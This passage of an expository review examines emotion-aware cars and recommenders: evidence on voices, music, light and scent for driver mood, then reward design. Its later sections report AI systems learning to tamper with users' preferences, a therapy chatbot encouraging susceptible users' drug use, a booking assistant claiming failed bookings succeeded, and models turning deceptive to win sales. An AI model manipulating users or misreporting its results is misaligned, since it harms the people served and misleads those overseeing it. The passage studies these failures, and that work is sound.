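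Drivers whose voice matched their mood had fewer than half as many accidents as those with a mismatched voice. They also talked to the voice more and felt more alert. The difference in accidents only just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance. Its F statistic (4.10, with 1 and 36 degrees of freedom) implies that matching explained about a tenth of the variation in accidents that remained after accounting for the separate effects of mood and voice. That is a respectable effect, but with ten people in each group, a few bad drivers could have changed it a lot. Nass, Jonsson and Harris report in a shorter account that matched drivers both paid more attention to the road and thought they did. In the fuller account, matched drivers tended to respond faster to a horn, but the difference was not significant.

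The experiment had no silent car or neutral voice, so it is unclear whether the matching voice helped or the mismatched one irritated and distracted drivers enough to cause accidents. The second possibility should worry carmakers. The researchers knew each driver's mood because they had just induced it, but a car would have to detect the mood and would sometimes choose the mismatched voice by mistake.

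The study by Jonsson and colleagues is also odd evidence for mood steering. Upset drivers did better with a subdued voice than with a cheerful one, and a voice meant to lift the commuter's spirits is closer to the cheerful one. The researchers measured how upset people were before the drive but reported no measure afterwards, which leaves open whether the voice changed their mood. They also warned against matching the driver's mood too quickly, since a voice that changes tone with every passing emotion would be exhausting to listen to.

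Harris and Nass tested a voice assistant that does try to change how drivers feel. In their 2011 experiment, summarised in a review by Braun and colleagues, 36 American students drove through frustrating traffic in a simulator. Some heard comments that made the situation sound less bad, some heard comments that made it sound worse, and some heard no comments. The first group reported less negative emotion and drove better than the other two. To make the commuter's situation sound less bad, the assistant might say that the van's driver probably hadn't seen her.

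This is stronger evidence than the matching study because it includes a group with no comments and measures both feeling and driving. It also fits Gross's model, since the comments target the driver's appraisal rather than the reaction that follows. The same review describes a larger set of laboratory studies with 299 Chinese drivers, which found that this kind of reframing brought angry and fearful drivers' perception of risk back to normal. However, those studies measured judgement, and drivers may still take risks that they judge correctly.

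The wording and tone of a car's voice both matter. Jonsson and colleagues cite earlier work in which feedback about poor driving clearly helped only when the voice blamed the road conditions rather than the driver. Braun and colleagues describe an experiment with 20 American drivers in which an angry-sounding voice made people more alert and less distracted. A system that aims only for a pleasant mood would never choose that voice, even though it may be safer.

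### Music

Music is the most obvious intervention, but findings conflict on happy music, which a car might well choose to change a sad driver's mood. Braun and colleagues report that 17 French drivers in a simulator drove worse with happy music, and better and more calmly with sad music. In a series of simulator studies with 132 American students, however, both happy and sad music led to fewer errors than silence.

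In a 2012 simulator experiment with 19 Dutch drivers, van der Zwaag and colleagues found that positive and negative music both calmed the drivers' breathing, compared with no music. If either kind does this, a car doesn't need to know how the driver feels to choose calming music, and ordinary radio might work as well. *Exploring Empathy for Emotion-Aware Vehicles* (Berens, Kitting and colleagues, 2026) reports that work by the same group also linked self-chosen music to less swerving in demanding conditions.

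Letting angry people choose their own music has had mixed results. In part of the American series, angry drivers who listened to music they had chosen drove more aggressively than those without music, but they also reacted faster, about as fast as drivers in a neutral mood. The music had no significant effect on their reported mood. A car that evaluated its playlist only by drivers' reported mood would have missed both the faster reactions and the dangerous increase in aggression.

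In one of the few tests on real roads, 22 Israeli students felt more positive when they drove with calming music. The effect weakened slightly with repetition, which matters much more to someone who commutes 200 days a year and hears the music whenever traffic is bad than it does in an experiment.

A trial would have to compare music chosen from the driver's detected mood with music the driver would have played anyway to show that sensing emotion adds anything. If the trial compared it with silence, any benefit could come from the music alone.

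### Light

Braun and colleagues' review covers three simulator experiments on coloured light, which gave different results. In a British study of 30 adults, blue light reduced feelings of anger and lowered systolic blood pressure. Hassib and colleagues (2019) put 12 German adults in a negative mood and found that they drove better with blue or orange light. The drivers' ratings of their own feelings didn't differ significantly, so Hassib and colleagues attributed the better driving to increased attention. In the third study, with 60 German drivers, the light made both angry and sad people worse at keeping to their lane, especially the angry ones.

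With only twelve people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest calming effect. Even if each person tried every colour, an experiment of that size would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it were large, about 0.9 standard deviations or more. But small samples can't explain all of the negative results, because the largest of the three studies found harm.

The review suggests that brightness, position and familiarity may decide whether a light calms or distracts. Familiarity would favour the commuter's car, since she would soon get used to its lights, while most simulator participants are seeing theirs for the first time. But these experiments don't directly test what her car does, because they added coloured light and her car dims its lights.

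### Breathing, scent and cool air

A car can also coach the driver. Paredes and colleagues (2018) had 24 American drivers in a simulator follow slow-breathing instructions, given either by voice or by touch. Braun and colleagues report that the drivers breathed more slowly, drove no less safely, and found the touch cues less distracting and more natural to follow. The slower breathing shows that the drivers followed the instructions, but it would take a separate measure to show that they felt calmer. The driving result suggests that the coaching did no harm, but it isn't evidence that the coaching improved their driving.

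Susindar and Ferris (2023), in *Evaluating Emotion Regulation Techniques for Supporting Driving Safety and Performance*, compared three ways of regulating drivers' emotions in a study funded by the US Department of Transportation. They split 46 adults into four groups. One followed a breathing guide on a screen near the dashboard, one heard a slow ambient track through headphones, one wore a lavender-scented seatbelt cover, and one got nothing. Everyone drove a simulator twice, once after the researchers had made them angry and once after a rigged prize wheel had made them happy.

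The course had at least 30 traffic lights that turned yellow as the driver approached. The researchers scored risk-taking as

risk score = (*N* − *T* − *S*) ÷ (*N* − *T*)

where *N* is the number of lights, *T* the number of tickets for running a red light, and *S* the number of stops. A driver who stops at every light scores 0, and one who gets through every light without a ticket scores 1.

| Group | Risk score, angry | Risk score, happy | Gap to the car in front, angry (seconds) | Workload, angry |
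|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.56 | 0.47 | 3.8 | 73 |
| Breathing guide | 0.46 | 0.38 | 3.6 | 58 |
| Slow music | 0.47 | 0.36 | 2.2 | 46 |
| Lavender | 0.43 | 0.52 | 7.3 | 48 |

Among angry drivers, both the breathing guide and the lavender significantly reduced risk-taking compared with no intervention. The difference between risk scores of 0.56 and 0.43 is about four more stops on a course of 30 lights with no tickets. Angry drivers also found the trip less demanding with music or lavender. But those with music followed the car ahead more closely than any other group, at barely more than the two seconds the researchers treated as safe. The only significant difference in following distance was between music and lavender. Lavender worked best with angry drivers but had the highest risk score with happy ones, so a car that misclassified excitement as anger might choose the least helpful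 response.

These numbers are uncertain. Judging by the statistics, the angry risk scores came from only 29 people across all four groups, and the workload scores from only 22. The researchers also played a high-pitched ringing noise for most of the drive to keep people angry, and the music group wore headphones. The music may have made the trip feel easier by covering up the noise, and a car has no comparable way to cover up a traffic jam. Susindar and Ferris collected emotion ratings before and after each drive but reported results only for driving and workload, so their study can't show whether any of the methods worked by changing people's feelings.

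Cool air has a more consistent record. Braun and colleagues report that in simulator studies with 67 German drivers, cool airstreams reduced fatigue, increased alertness and improved driving, and that the drivers liked them. But the studies addressed sleepiness, which is easier to define than a bad mood and has a more direct remedy. The result supports a feature like Jaguar Land Rover's, which lowers the temperature when the driver yawns, but not cooling the cabin because someone is sad.

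### Strategies tested side by side

Interventions are hard to rank when different teams test them on different people. *Improving Driver Emotions with Affective Strategies* (Braun, Schubert and colleagues, 2019) compared four strategies and a baseline with no strategy on the same 60 people in a high-fidelity BMW simulator. Half recalled an event that had made them angry, wrote it down, and then retold it aloud while driving. The other half did the same with a sad event. The researchers systematically varied the order of the five conditions so that no strategy always came first, and people rated the strength of the emotion before and after each condition.

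The first strategy was a strip of coloured light under the dashboard, purple-blue for anger and green-yellow for sadness. The second was a full-screen angry or sad emoticon. The third was a voice that said it had detected distraction and offered the radio. The fourth was an "empathic" voice that asked whether the driver was all right, said it sometimes felt the same way, and offered music.

The empathic voice improved negative states most, and people liked it best, though some resented the idea of a paternalistic car. The other strategies had problems that a satisfaction survey could miss. Coloured light worsened lane-keeping, and the emoticon could make a bad mood worse. With the plain voice assistant, emotion-recognition software recorded a more positive mood, but drivers were more distracted and drove worse. A system rewarded for positive mood readings would learn to keep using that assistant.

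Even for the empathic voice, Braun and colleagues' review reports a benefit only to feelings, not to driving. That benefit may also be smaller than reported. After drivers describe an infuriating memory and the car asks if they are all right, they can guess what rating the researchers hope for. The two voices also differed in more than empathy, because the plain one told drivers they were distracted, which sounds like criticism, and the empathic one did not.

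An actor recorded both voices, and the virtual passenger in the 2005 experiment also had a fixed script. An assistant built on a language model composes its own replies. It might reframe a traffic jam better than any script, or it might keep the commuter talking while she tries to merge. Experiments with fixed lines can't show which is more likely, so a carmaker that switches to a language model needs to test for distraction again.

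Berens and colleagues compared five strategies in 2026 and got a different ranking. Eighteen people, half of them daily commuters and half aged 18 to 24, drove a simulator through a sad, a rushed and an aggressive-driver scenario while a hidden person operated the responses. Music ranked first, at 150 beats per minute for sadness and 75 to 80 for the other two scenarios. Coloured light ranked second and the voice assistant third, with emojis and seat vibration last.

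The ranking reflects what people expect to work. Participants rated how far they agreed with the statement "I can imagine that this strategy influences my emotions". On a scale from −2 to 2, music averaged 1.44. The strategies appeared in the same order in every scenario, with emojis first and the voice last, so familiarity or tiredness could have affected the scores. The researchers didn't measure driving. Participants ranked light second, although it had made lane-keeping worse in the larger BMW study, so anyone choosing features from the ratings alone would miss that effect.

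### When the outcomes come apart

A feature can be popular even when it misreads people. *Soundscape System Based on Passenger Emotion and Conversation Perception of Autonomous Vehicles* (Chang, Kang and colleagues, 2025) describes a Hyundai system that reads passengers' faces and plays music to match. Sixteen people tried it in a self-driving test car and gave it 8.4 out of 10. In an earlier test on stored photographs, its software had correctly labelled only 482 of 1,603 sad faces, or 30%. The trial didn't compare the system with a good playlist and no camera, which might have made the passengers just as happy. The system also plays melancholic music to people it classifies as sad, so it matches their mood rather than trying to lift it.

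Carmakers and their partners often collect people's opinions of these features. For *A Study on Commuting Therapy*, a master's thesis supervised partly at Polestar, Lu (2024) tested music, scent, light, an animation, massage and moving air in a virtual-reality car. People liked the music, the scent and the physical sensations, but were divided over the lights and the animation. Such opinions help designers decide what to build, but they don't show whether the finished car will make anyone calmer or safer.

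Well-meant interventions can also help one driver and harm another. In an experiment that Braun and colleagues describe, 55 American drivers on real roads received warnings of congestion ahead, which were meant to prevent anger. Those prone to anger drove less aggressively, but the rest drove more aggressively. The average effect across both groups could be near zero, and a seller who tested only anger-prone drivers would report a success. If the commuter is normally patient, the same warning might put her in a bad mood before she reaches the traffic.

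| Intervention | People | Effect on feelings | Effect on driving | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice that matches the driver's mood | 40 | Not reported | Under half the accidents of a mismatched voice | Jonsson and colleagues |
| Voice that reframes frustrating events | 36 | Less negative | Better | Braun and colleagues' review |
| Blue or orange light | 12 | No significant change | Better | Braun and colleagues' review |
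| Coloured light | 60 | Less improvement than with the empathic voice | Worse lane-keeping | Braun and colleagues' experiment and the review |
| Plain voice offering the radio | 60 | More positive, according to software | Worse, with more distraction | Braun and colleagues' review |
| Slow-breathing instructions | 24 | Slower breathing | No loss of safety | Braun and colleagues' review |
| Lavender, angry drivers | 46, in four groups | Not reported | Fewer yellow lights run | Susindar and Ferris |
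| Music chosen by mood | 18 | People could imagine an effect | Not measured | Berens and colleagues |

Only the reframing voice has a reported benefit in both columns, and the evidence for it is one simulator study of 36 students. All the studies in the table used simulators, where a crash hurts no one. In most of them, software didn't have to detect how the driver felt, so they tested only the part of the commuter's system that tries to change the emotion.

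### The evidence from homes

A distracting light does less harm at home than in a moving car, but success is harder to define. A home system might be designed to make evenings more pleasant, improve sleep or reduce arguments, and each of these goals needs its own measurement over days or weeks.

The personalised music player built by Joris Janssen, Egon van den Broek and Joyce Westerink comes closer to such a test than most car experiments do. It recorded each listener's bodily reactions to their own music, built a model of that person, and used the model to choose songs that should move them towards a target mood. In 2012 they reported that, in trials lasting several weeks in everyday conditions, the models worked despite noisy data and large differences between people. Those differences suggest that a single "relaxing" playlist may not work for everybody, and that in a living room, a song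 that calms one person may annoy another.

Older people are a common target for home systems, because many of them live alone. *A Music Interaction System Based on the Emotional Recognition of Older Adults* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, JMIR Aging, 2026) describes a sofa that would estimate its user's emotion from their face and adjust the music and the backrest. In the experiment, 68 healthy people aged 60 to 75 sat in a comfortable chair wearing electrodes and listened to four clips that the researchers had chosen, plus white noise for comparison. The experiment didn't test the sofa, and nothing in the setup responded to how the participants felt.

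The clips covered the four combinations of pleasant or unpleasant and energetic or subdued. Brain activity differed between them, and the researchers concluded that pleasant, energetic music can soothe older people. They based this partly on a fatigue index, which divides the power of slower brain waves (theta and alpha) by that of faster ones (beta). The index calculated from the published shares of power is about 1.5 for pleasant, energetic music, 2.0 for slow, gloomy music, 3.2 for pleasant, calm music, 3.5 for white noise and 4.7 for tense music.

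A low score on this index means that someone is less fatigued, which isn't the same as being soothed. Zhou and colleagues themselves link the strong beta waves during the energetic clip to emotional arousal. Their sofa would play calm music to a stressed user, but calm, pleasant music scored almost the same as white noise on their index. They also acknowledge that they made many statistical comparisons without strict correction, which raises the chance of false positives, and that they have not yet evaluated the part of the system that responds to the user. The experiment shows that different music affects older people's brains differently, but not whether the sofa would make anyone feel better.

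Lighting raises a similar problem. The experiments on coloured light described above took place in car simulators, where people concentrated on a road for a short time. In a living room the light may stay on for hours, and evening light can affect sleep. If a lamp turns orange and its owner reports feeling cosy ten minutes later, that is evidence that they like the light. To find out whether it did them good, researchers would also have to ask how they slept and compare that with evenings when the lamp didn't change.

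## Setting the target mood and the reward

A mood-sensing lamp can please its owner without benefiting them, and its software will pursue whichever of these outcomes its designers measure. The designers choose the outcome when they set the target mood and the reward, which is the number the software is built to increase. If the target mood and the reward conflict, the software follows the reward because that is all it optimises.

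### Who picks the target

The simplest way to set the target mood is to let the person choose it. *Flow Moods* (Bontempelli, Chapus and colleagues, 2022) describes how the French music service Deezer lets listeners choose a mood for its automatic playlist. Professional curators label songs by mood, and software combines their labels with an analysis of the sound and of people's listening habits. Deezer needs no emotion detector for this, because listeners usually know how they want to feel.

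In most of the car designs described earlier, the manufacturer picks the target mood. Jaguar Land Rover, for example, decided that a stressed driver should see calming colours. Manufacturers can have good reasons for choosing, since a driver who wants to stay furious could endanger other people on the road. If the commuter drove a delivery van, her employer might want her alert until the last parcel, while she would rather unwind. An advertiser might prefer whatever mood makes her stop for coffee. She would struggle to tell who had chosen the mood, because she would notice only the light and the music.

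The mood a user selects can also differ from the one the software rewards. *Affective Music Recommendation* (Chan, Bannister and colleagues, 2026) describes a recommender from the Canadian company LUCID, which serves people with dementia and other conditions as well as ordinary consumers. Consumers can choose an energize, focus, calm or sleep mode. But the version the researchers evaluated rewarded higher valence and higher arousal equally, although someone trying to sleep wants lower arousal. The formula allows a negative weight for arousal, and the researchers list adjusting the weights to the listener's stated aim as future work. A buyer should therefore ask for the weights as well as the mode names.

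### Matching, shifting or keeping quiet

Some systems follow the person's current mood instead of aiming for a fixed one. *Mood-based On-Car Music Recommendations* (2020) points out that people sometimes use music to confirm the mood they are in and sometimes to get out of a bad one. Chavali and Menezes (2025), in *Words to Waves*, built a system for the first purpose that recommends songs expressing the mood a listener describes in writing. *What If Your Car Would Care?* (2020), which explores uses for emotion-sensing cars, describes a voice assistant that stops talking when the mood in the car is bad.

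These designs fail differently when the detector is wrong. If the car mistakes the commuter's squint for sadness, a system that matches her mood will play gloomy songs even though she is content. If the songs then make her sad, the next reading will be correct and the gloomy songs will continue. A system that tries to shift her mood will play something cheerful, which may irritate her but won't make her sad. A system that stays silent does little harm unless she needed to hear something.

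### Fixed rules, bandits and reinforcement learning

The commuter's car, as first described, follows a fixed rule for when to dim the lights and play slow music. Anyone who reads the rule can predict what the car will do, but the rule won't change if slow music annoys the commuter.

A bandit is one of the simplest kinds of learning system. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", because the problem is like choosing which of several machines to keep playing. The software tries each playlist, keeps an average of the rewards that followed, and mostly plays the one with the best average. Occasionally it tries another, in case the averages are out of date. If the slow playlist has averaged 0.20 over ten drives and scores 0.09 on the eleventh, its average drops to 0.19.

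Reinforcement learning also gives a choice credit for what happens later. It adds up future rewards and discounts the distant ones:

total = *r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …

Here *r* is the reward at each step, and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. If γ is 0, only the next reward counts. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) gives an example from music streaming, with γ at 0.9 and this reward for each track:

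reward = 1 if the listener likes the track + 0.1 × the share of the track played

The reward formula has no term for how the listener feels. Before discounting, a like earns the same reward as ten tracks played to the end. With discounting, an endless session of fully played but unliked tracks adds up to only 0.1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 1, the same as one immediate like.

According to *Agentic AI* (2026), large platforms converged on behaviour such as viewing time, completion, shares and comments as their main evidence of what people want. People produce this evidence constantly but rarely report their mood. LUCID's logs contain 57,822 plays but only 5,319 mood ratings from the end of a session. So a designer who wants software to learn quickly has a practical reason to reward behaviour, even without a commercial one.

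Carmakers may be better able to measure something like mood, if their detectors work. *Researchers Submit Patent Application, "Vehicle", for Approval (USPTO 20240100908)* (2024) summarises a design that estimates occupants' emotions, partly from wearable devices and social media, then adjusts the cabin and learns from how the emotions change.

This kind of learning usually requires experimenting on the user. To find out whether fast music helps the commuter merge onto a motorway, the car has to play it while she merges. LUCID's developers ruled this out because a person with dementia may be unable to skip a song or report distress. Instead, they trained their recommender against a "world model", a network that had learned from past sessions to predict how a listener would respond to a song.

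### How a small weight changes the playlist

Suppose the commuter's music service has two playlists for the evening. The calm one raises her mood by 0.20 on the scale from −1 to 1, and she listens for 20 minutes. The melancholy one lowers her mood by 0.05, but she listens for 35 minutes. A system rewarded for mood change will play the calm one, and a system rewarded for minutes will play the melancholy one. A company that cares about both might use

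reward = mood change + *w* × minutes

where *w* is the value it places on a minute of listening. The two playlists tie when 0.20 + 20*w* = −0.05 + 35*w*, so *w* = 0.25 ÷ 15, or about 0.017.

| Value of a minute (*w*) | Calm playlist | Melancholy playlist | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | −0.05 | Calm |
| 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.30 | Calm |
| 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.65 | Melancholy |
| 0.05 | 1.20 | 1.70 | Melancholy |

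Raising the weight from just 0.016 to 0.018 switches the system from nearly always playing the calm playlist to nearly always playing the melancholy one, although each affects her exactly as before. A designer can easily cause this switch by accident by confusing hours with minutes. A weight of 1 per hour is about 0.017 per minute, which produces a tie. If the designer enters 1 but the software counts minutes, the scores become 20.20 and 34.95, and mood hardly affects the choice.

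The result also depends on the setting. If her drive home lasts 25 minutes, the melancholy playlist can gain only five minutes over the calm one. If the effects on her mood are the same, the choice then flips at *w* = 0.05. Her living room has no such time limit, so the same software could pick the calm playlist in the car but the melancholy one at home. One remedy is to maximise minutes only among playlists that don't lower her mood. The software would then never pick the melancholy one, whatever the value of *w*.

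Chan and colleagues found a similar trade-off in simulation. With all the weight on valence and arousal, their recommender raised predicted valence by 4.0% and arousal by 3.7% compared with a copy of the existing recommender, but predicted engagement, the share of each song played, fell by 5.2%. They trained and scored the recommender with the same world model, and they warn that some of the gain may come from exploiting the model's errors. A version that always took the highest-scoring song scored far better on predicted mood but used only about 0.2% of the 6,988-song catalogue, or roughly 14 songs.

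Another reason for doubt is that the world model predicted mood almost as well when the researchers hid the song it was evaluating. It relied mainly on the listener's history, so it may be good at predicting who will feel better but poor at predicting which song would help.

The simulated feed in *Causally-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Emotion-Aware Social Media Recommendation* (Jain, Pitsko and colleagues, 2025) switches between rewards instead of blending them. It ranks videos by engagement while a user seems stable, then changes to a reward that favours recovery if negative emotions persist for three days. The paper reports better recovery with little loss of engagement. However, the software infers emotions from behaviour, labelling steady viewing with lots of interaction "happy" and heavy scrolling with little watching "stressed", so the feed could make its 1,000 simulated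 users "happier" just by getting them to watch more.

### When the reward is a smile

Since the commuter's car can't measure her mood directly, its designers might reward it for every smile the camera detects. The software would then try different actions and keep the ones that produced smiles, so its reward would rise every week even if she felt no better. Calm music would earn little reward, because relaxed people often look neutral. A joke would earn more, even after she had tired of it. Asking her to smile or starting a conversation might earn more still, because people smile out of politeness. If the detector confused squints with smiles, the software could even learn to adjust the lights until she squinted.

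Real drivers' faces can mislead just as badly. Abdić and Fridman's *Detecting Driver Frustration from Audio and Video in the Wild* shows two people using a voice-based navigation system. The one who looks more frustrated rated their frustration 1 out of 10, and the other rated theirs 9. The pair is a hand-picked illustration, but a car rewarded for removing frustrated expressions would have tried to help the wrong driver.

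*Face valuing* (2016) describes a sounder way to use expressions. People gave the software explicit rewards, and it learned which of their expressions went with satisfaction, so it needed far fewer of them afterwards. This avoids assuming that a smile means the same thing on every face. A car using this method would still occasionally need new explicit rewards, because once a system learns to provoke an expression, that expression may no longer reflect the feeling.

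Voice assistants can have the same problem when the reward is an emotion score instead of a smile. *RLVER* (2025) describes a language model trained to be empathetic by talking to a simulated user, whose emotion score runs from 0 to 100. The reward is the final score divided by 100. The developers chose this score because they expected it to be harder to game than a reward learned by another network. Even so, the model learns to satisfy a simulated user, and it would have to be tested with real people to find out whether it comforts them.

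### Systems that change the people they serve

In the playlist example, the commuter's tastes stayed the same while the software learned about them. A system she uses every day can also change what she likes and how she reacts, and some of those changes make it easier for the system to get a high reward.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, consider software that predicts what people will click. It can become more accurate by predicting better, or by changing people until they are easier to predict. They call an incentive "hidden" when it exists but the training method doesn't lead the software to act on it. Training on immediate rewards alone should hide any incentive to influence people now for a benefit later.

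They tested this with a game in which one move loses half a point now but gains a full point on the next turn. Software trained only on the immediate reward almost never made that move. When they trained many copies at once and repeatedly replaced the worst performers with copies of the best, the software often made it. In a toy news recommender, the same selection process made simulated users' interests drift faster and further. Rotating the copies between separate environments, so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence, fixed the problem in the game but not in the recommender.

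A carmaker could repeat this selection process without noticing. It might train each version of its mood software only on the next reading, then compare versions across its cars and keep the one that drivers use most after six months. The comparison would favour versions that influence drivers over the long term, even though the training didn't.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) gives a precise test for this kind of influence. Software exploits user tampering if, in some situation, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend if recommendations couldn't change the user. In the paper's simulation, a system made 30 recommendations from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources. Seeing the opposing side's posts made the simulated users more attached to their own side.

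With left-wing users, the system spent about the first quarter of the session finding out their views. It then showed them mostly right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked. This made them more partisan, and the system spent the second half showing them left-wing posts. A much simpler system, which chose at random for ten turns and then stayed with the most successful source, earned similar rewards. The first system therefore learned to tamper with users even though doing so gained it almost nothing.

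A mood-steering car could learn something similar if its designers rewarded only improvements in mood. If traffic lowers the commuter's mood by 0.4 and music then raises it by 0.2, the car gets a reward of 0.2. A car that avoided the traffic would get 0. If the designers also count the fall, the first car gets −0.2 and the second still gets 0, so the car that avoided the traffic correctly ranks higher.

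*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes measuring a recommender's influence before release. The researchers use past data to model how preferences change, then simulate people using the new system. They score its recommendations against people's preferences at the time, their initial preferences, and the "natural" preferences they would have developed with random recommendations.

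| Simulated recommender | Value by current preferences | Value by starting preferences | Value by natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimises the next step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Optimises the long run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Optimises the long run on all three measures | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The first column shows what engagement figures would capture, and the ordinary long-run system scores by far the highest on it. Judged by people's starting preferences, its recommendations had slightly negative value. Training on all three measures corrected this but reduced engagement by about 30%. The researchers deliberately built a simulation in which a system could gain by changing people's preferences, so the results show that the problem can arise, not how common it is.

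It is also unclear whether a person's earlier or later preferences should count. If the commuter comes to love slow jazz, her earlier preferences still count against playing it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) models this by letting a person's reward function change, so that she can value the same event differently before and after the change. It compares eight natural definitions of alignment and concludes that each may either allow undesirable influence or be too cautious to use.

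*Constructive Alignment* (July 2026) instead proposes limiting how far a system may move someone's preferences, both in a single step and in total over a period. Both changes are measured against a baseline. Where preferences can't be observed, it allows comparing choices made in a fixed situation. For example, a carmaker could check how often the commuter picks slow music when the car suggests nothing.

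### Assistants that learn whom to influence

A talking assistant can influence people in more ways than a playlist can. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about temptations such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users would reward the chatbot for encouraging them to give in, it learned to recognise those users and encourage them, while behaving properly with the rest.

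The remedies worked poorly. Adding safety examples did little to improve the therapy chatbot's behaviour, even at up to 75% of the training data. A booking assistant learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. When the researchers used a second model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the assistant stopped lying but began talking users out of their trips. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change. No real users took part, and the models were small by today's standards, although the behaviour also appeared in the largest one tested.

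A car company's average satisfaction figures would hide this. If 2% of 100,000 drivers are susceptible, that is 2,000 people, and a mood detector would give the assistant an extra clue about who they are and when to approach them.

Competition for customers may add to the pressure. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, and such behaviour appeared even when the researchers told the models to stay truthful.

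Evidence from real users is rarer and supports a weaker claim. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (June 2026) reports a randomised experiment on a working platform. A campaign meant to promote social good temporarily changed what people did there, the recommender learned from that behaviour, and the platform was more engaging even after the campaign ended. Because the campaign caused the change in behaviour, the experiment doesn't show that a recommender can learn to cause such a change itself. A car could similarly mistake the music someone chose during a bad month for their lasting taste.

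### Who earns money from the driver's mood

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually moves people's preferences in profitable directions while appearing to serve them. Carmakers hope to sell through their assistants, which gives them a motive to do this. Carscoops reports that GM is developing its own assistant to anticipate drivers' needs. GM's $10.5 billion is for all of its software and subscriptions, so it doesn't measure what an assistant earns, let alone one that responds to mood.

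Carmakers already charge drivers for software. Mercedes at one point charged owners of some electric cars $1,200 a year for faster acceleration, according to Fortune (2024). Advertising based on drivers' behaviour has at least reached trials. The Truth About Cars' *Ford Files Patent for Targeted Ads Inside the Vehicle* reports that GM ran pilot programmes that tracked what customers listened to, hoping advertisers could use the data.

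The more intrusive ideas are in patent documents. Motor1's *Ford Patents System for In-Vehicle Advertisements* describes a filing for a system that would choose adverts using the car's route, speed and destination. The system could listen to the cabin, show fewer adverts during conversations, play one when the car is quiet, and estimate how many a person will tolerate. That estimate could easily be turned into a reward for showing as many adverts as possible without losing the customer. Ford told Fortune that a patent application does not indicate its business or product plans.

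Two granted US patents describe systems similar to the commuter's coffee stop. Nissan's *System and method of displaying in-vehicle advertising content* (2023) generates adverts from data the vehicle sends out. *Vehicle advertisement display system* (2022) selects an advert to match an occupant's detected state or movement, though its summary doesn't mention emotion. There is no public evidence that any carmaker sells offers timed to a driver's emotions.

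If one did, payment could weaken the incentive to fix the detector. Suppose the coffee shop pays for each suggestion and the car makes one whenever it labels the commuter "stressed". With the 80% detector described earlier, 180 of every 260 alerts are false, so 69% of the income comes from moments when she isn't stressed. Raising the detector's specificity to 95% would cut the alerts to 125. The carmaker would then lose more than half its income by detecting her stress more accurately, unless the coffee shop paid only when she said afterwards that the stop had helped.

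## Learning from experiments on feeds and music recommenders

Social media feeds and music services already choose what millions of people see and hear, and researchers have measured how some of those choices affect people's feelings. Most of their experiments are much larger than the simulator studies of drivers. Several took place in everyday life, with people who couldn't easily tell what the researchers had changed.

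Many of these studies report effects in standard deviations, which compare a change with how much people ordinarily differ. Among 100 people ranked by mood, an improvement of 0.2 standard deviations would move someone in the middle up about eight places, while an improvement of 0.02 would move them up less than one place.

### Facebook's emotional contagion experiment

For a week in January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users to see whether emotions spread between friends online. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014), in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, describe two parallel experiments. In one, the software hid some of the friends' posts that contained a positive word. In the other, it hid some that contained a negative word. Each user had a fixed chance, between 10% and 90%, of missing any such post when they loaded the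 feed. Control groups missed a similar share of posts at random.

The researchers then counted the emotional words in participants' own posts. When the feed held fewer positive posts, the share of positive words fell by 0.1 percentage points and the share of negative words rose by 0.04. When it held fewer negative posts, negative words fell by 0.07 points and positive words rose by 0.06. Participants wrote about 200 words each that week, so a drop of 0.1 points is roughly one fewer positive word for every five people. The largest of these effects was 0.02 standard deviations. Kramer and colleagues give the smallest as 0.001, but the test statistic printed beside it corresponds to about 0.01, so their figure may be an error.

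The researchers argued that such small effects still matter because Facebook is so big. They estimated that even an effect size of 0.001 would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day in early 2013. That argument is worth a regulator's attention, but it doesn't help someone deciding whether a system will change one driver's mood.

The word counts are the weakest part of the study. The software classed a post as positive if it contained a single positive word, so "not happy" would count. Random mistakes like this would tend to make a real effect look smaller. The more serious problem is that nobody asked the users how they felt. Someone whose friends seem less cheerful may write less cheerfully to fit in, without feeling any worse. The researchers replied that imitation alone can't explain why hiding negative posts made people write more positive words, but their evidence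 for this comes from the weakest effects in the study.

Hiding positive posts also made people write 3.3% fewer words, and hiding negative posts made them write 0.3% fewer. A platform that rewards activity would therefore have a reason to keep emotional posts in its feeds.

The dispute over consent became better known than the results. Kramer and colleagues treated users' acceptance of Facebook's general data policy as informed consent. Cornell University, where two of them had worked on the study, had decided that its ethics rules for human research didn't apply, because Facebook ran the experiment for its own purposes. In July 2014 the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, accepted in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook, as a private company, didn't have to follow US rules on human-subjects research. But Verma was concerned that the company's practices might not have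 fully respected the principles of getting informed consent and letting people opt out. A carmaker that tests playlists on its customers could rely on its terms of service in the same way.

### What engagement ranking does to readers

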